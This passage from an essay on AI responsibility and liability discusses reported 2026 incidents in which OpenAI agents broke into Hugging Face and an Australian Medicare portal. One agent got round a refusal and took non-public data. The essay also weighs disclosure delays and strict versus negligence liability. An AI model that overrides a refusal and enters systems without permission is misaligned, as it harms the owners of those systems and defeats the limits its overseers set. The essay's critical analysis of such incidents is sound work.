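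It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, a program that spread through the early internet in 1988 and crashed thousands of computers. Robert Morris, the graduate student who released it, hadn't meant to do damage, but a court convicted him because he had meant to enter computers without permission. OpenAI's staff apparently had no such intent. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the agents' actions would probably have broken the American law if a person had done the same. It also raises the question of whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly should be an offence.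 Matthias' gap may thus be wider in criminal law, which often requires intent, than in ethics.

### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards when it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the government keeps for security tips from the public.

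OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angrier about the delay. According to AP's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, he said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

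A catastrophist would notice that the agent met a refusal and found a way round it. An enthusiast could reply that it was doing useful research, and that the government has since published the information the agent took. A critic has the best case, which is about people rather than agents. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend", as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That may partly excuse the break-in, but not the 29 days between 12 August and the email, when people at the company knew. In that time the government couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about, and somebody with worse intentions might have found it.

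The government also made mistakes. It failed to detect the breach, nobody noticed the email for about a day and a half, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. These failures don't reduce OpenAI's responsibility, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among everyone at fault.

### Whether the promised future relieves companies of responsibility

Koselleck claims that a promised future gives people responsibility and also relieves them of it. AI companies' statements clearly fit the first part of this claim. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI took the risks very seriously and that government and industry could manage them together. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues object that such statements leave out responsibility for creating the danger.

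OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face attack fits the second half less well. The company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", described signs that its staff had missed and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold at considerable cost. Accepting a cost is better evidence of responsibility than promising to be careful. But OpenAI also called the attack a warning "for us and for the world", predicted that other companies' models would soon be as capable, and described dangerous actions "that no human directed". A factory owner could also say that no human directed a chemical leak, but would still be responsible for it. The report doesn't mention compensation for Hugging Face.

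Amodei took on responsibility for an attack his company hadn't carried out. He wrote that every leading AI company should act as if the attack had been its own, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. This is an admirable way to approach future tests, but it would be a mistake to let it make people forget which company ran the last one.

Talk of a race fits Koselleck's claim best. In his speech at the UN Security Council on 23 September, Bengio said the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful. In his October letter, he quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had resigned themselves to the race and tried only to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people feel responsible for their own part of the project, but not for whether it goes ahead.

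Altman rejected fatalism at the same Council meeting, saying that "we have a choice in front of us". Bengio agreed, but thought the companies' leaders weren't behaving as if they believed it. The pauses and outside evaluators since the summer suggest that the leaders now believe it somewhat more. Koselleck's claim therefore fairly describes a temptation, but it isn't a law, since a company can talk about an extraordinary future and still accept blame, pay for damage and stop.

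### From a date to a duty

What anyone ought to do about AI depends not only on when it will reach some level, but also on whose losses matter and how much, who is able to act, and who is at fault for what has already happened. Three people who all expect AGI by 2028 could therefore reach different conclusions. The first cares most about future generations and wants governments to slow AGI down. The second has a sick daughter, thinks the risk is small and wants AGI sooner. The third thinks neither of the others can change the date much, and wants companies to pay for the damage their agents do in the meantime.

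The third person might want strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that they should apply it to advanced AI too. By the companies' own account, their models are getting better at hacking and no safeguard is perfect, so some danger remains however careful they are. He admits that his proposal won't calm fears of extinction. A forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, likewise argues that current models are worrying enough to justify such a rule, whether or not AI threatens humanity's existence.

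Most American liability depends on negligence, so a victim has to show the company was careless. Suppose each test of a hacking model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 million of damage to outsiders, even with reasonable care. The expected damage is $10,000 per test. A careful company pays none of this under negligence, so it may run thousands of tests that are hardly worth doing. Strict liability would make it pay for all the damage, which gives it a reason to run only tests worth more than $10,000 to it.

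An enthusiast can reasonably reply that strict liability might lead innovators to abandon tests that do far more good than harm. If Nordhaus is right that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create, strict liability would make them pay for all the damage while they collect a small part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence rules in an article on liability for the models that underlie today's AI systems. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they consider AI socially useful, but that negligence rules can still push companies to test more carefully.

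Negligence would probably be enough to hold OpenAI liable for July's attack, given what the company has admitted. Strict liability would matter more when a company had done everything right and its agents still broke into someone's computers. *Acting with AI* (2026) compares such cases with the legal rules for employees. An employer usually has to pay if a delivery driver hits someone during a small detour, but not if the driver has gone off on a long personal errand. The paper also uses strict product liability for cases where an agent drifts from its task. That seems necessary because a victim can sue the driver when the employer isn't liable, but an agent has no money to pay damages.

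A catastrophist can support strict liability too, but can't rely on it alone, because lawsuits, like market correction, are of limited use when a disaster bankrupts the company or leaves nobody alive to sue. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 may therefore want strict liability for damage that courts can remedy, and licences or inspections to prevent damage they can't. A sceptic who expects no AGI this century could want the same liability rule for the sake of the next company in Hugging Face's position.

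From December 2026, a new European product liability directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Claimants will have to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but their claims won't depend on when AGI will arrive.
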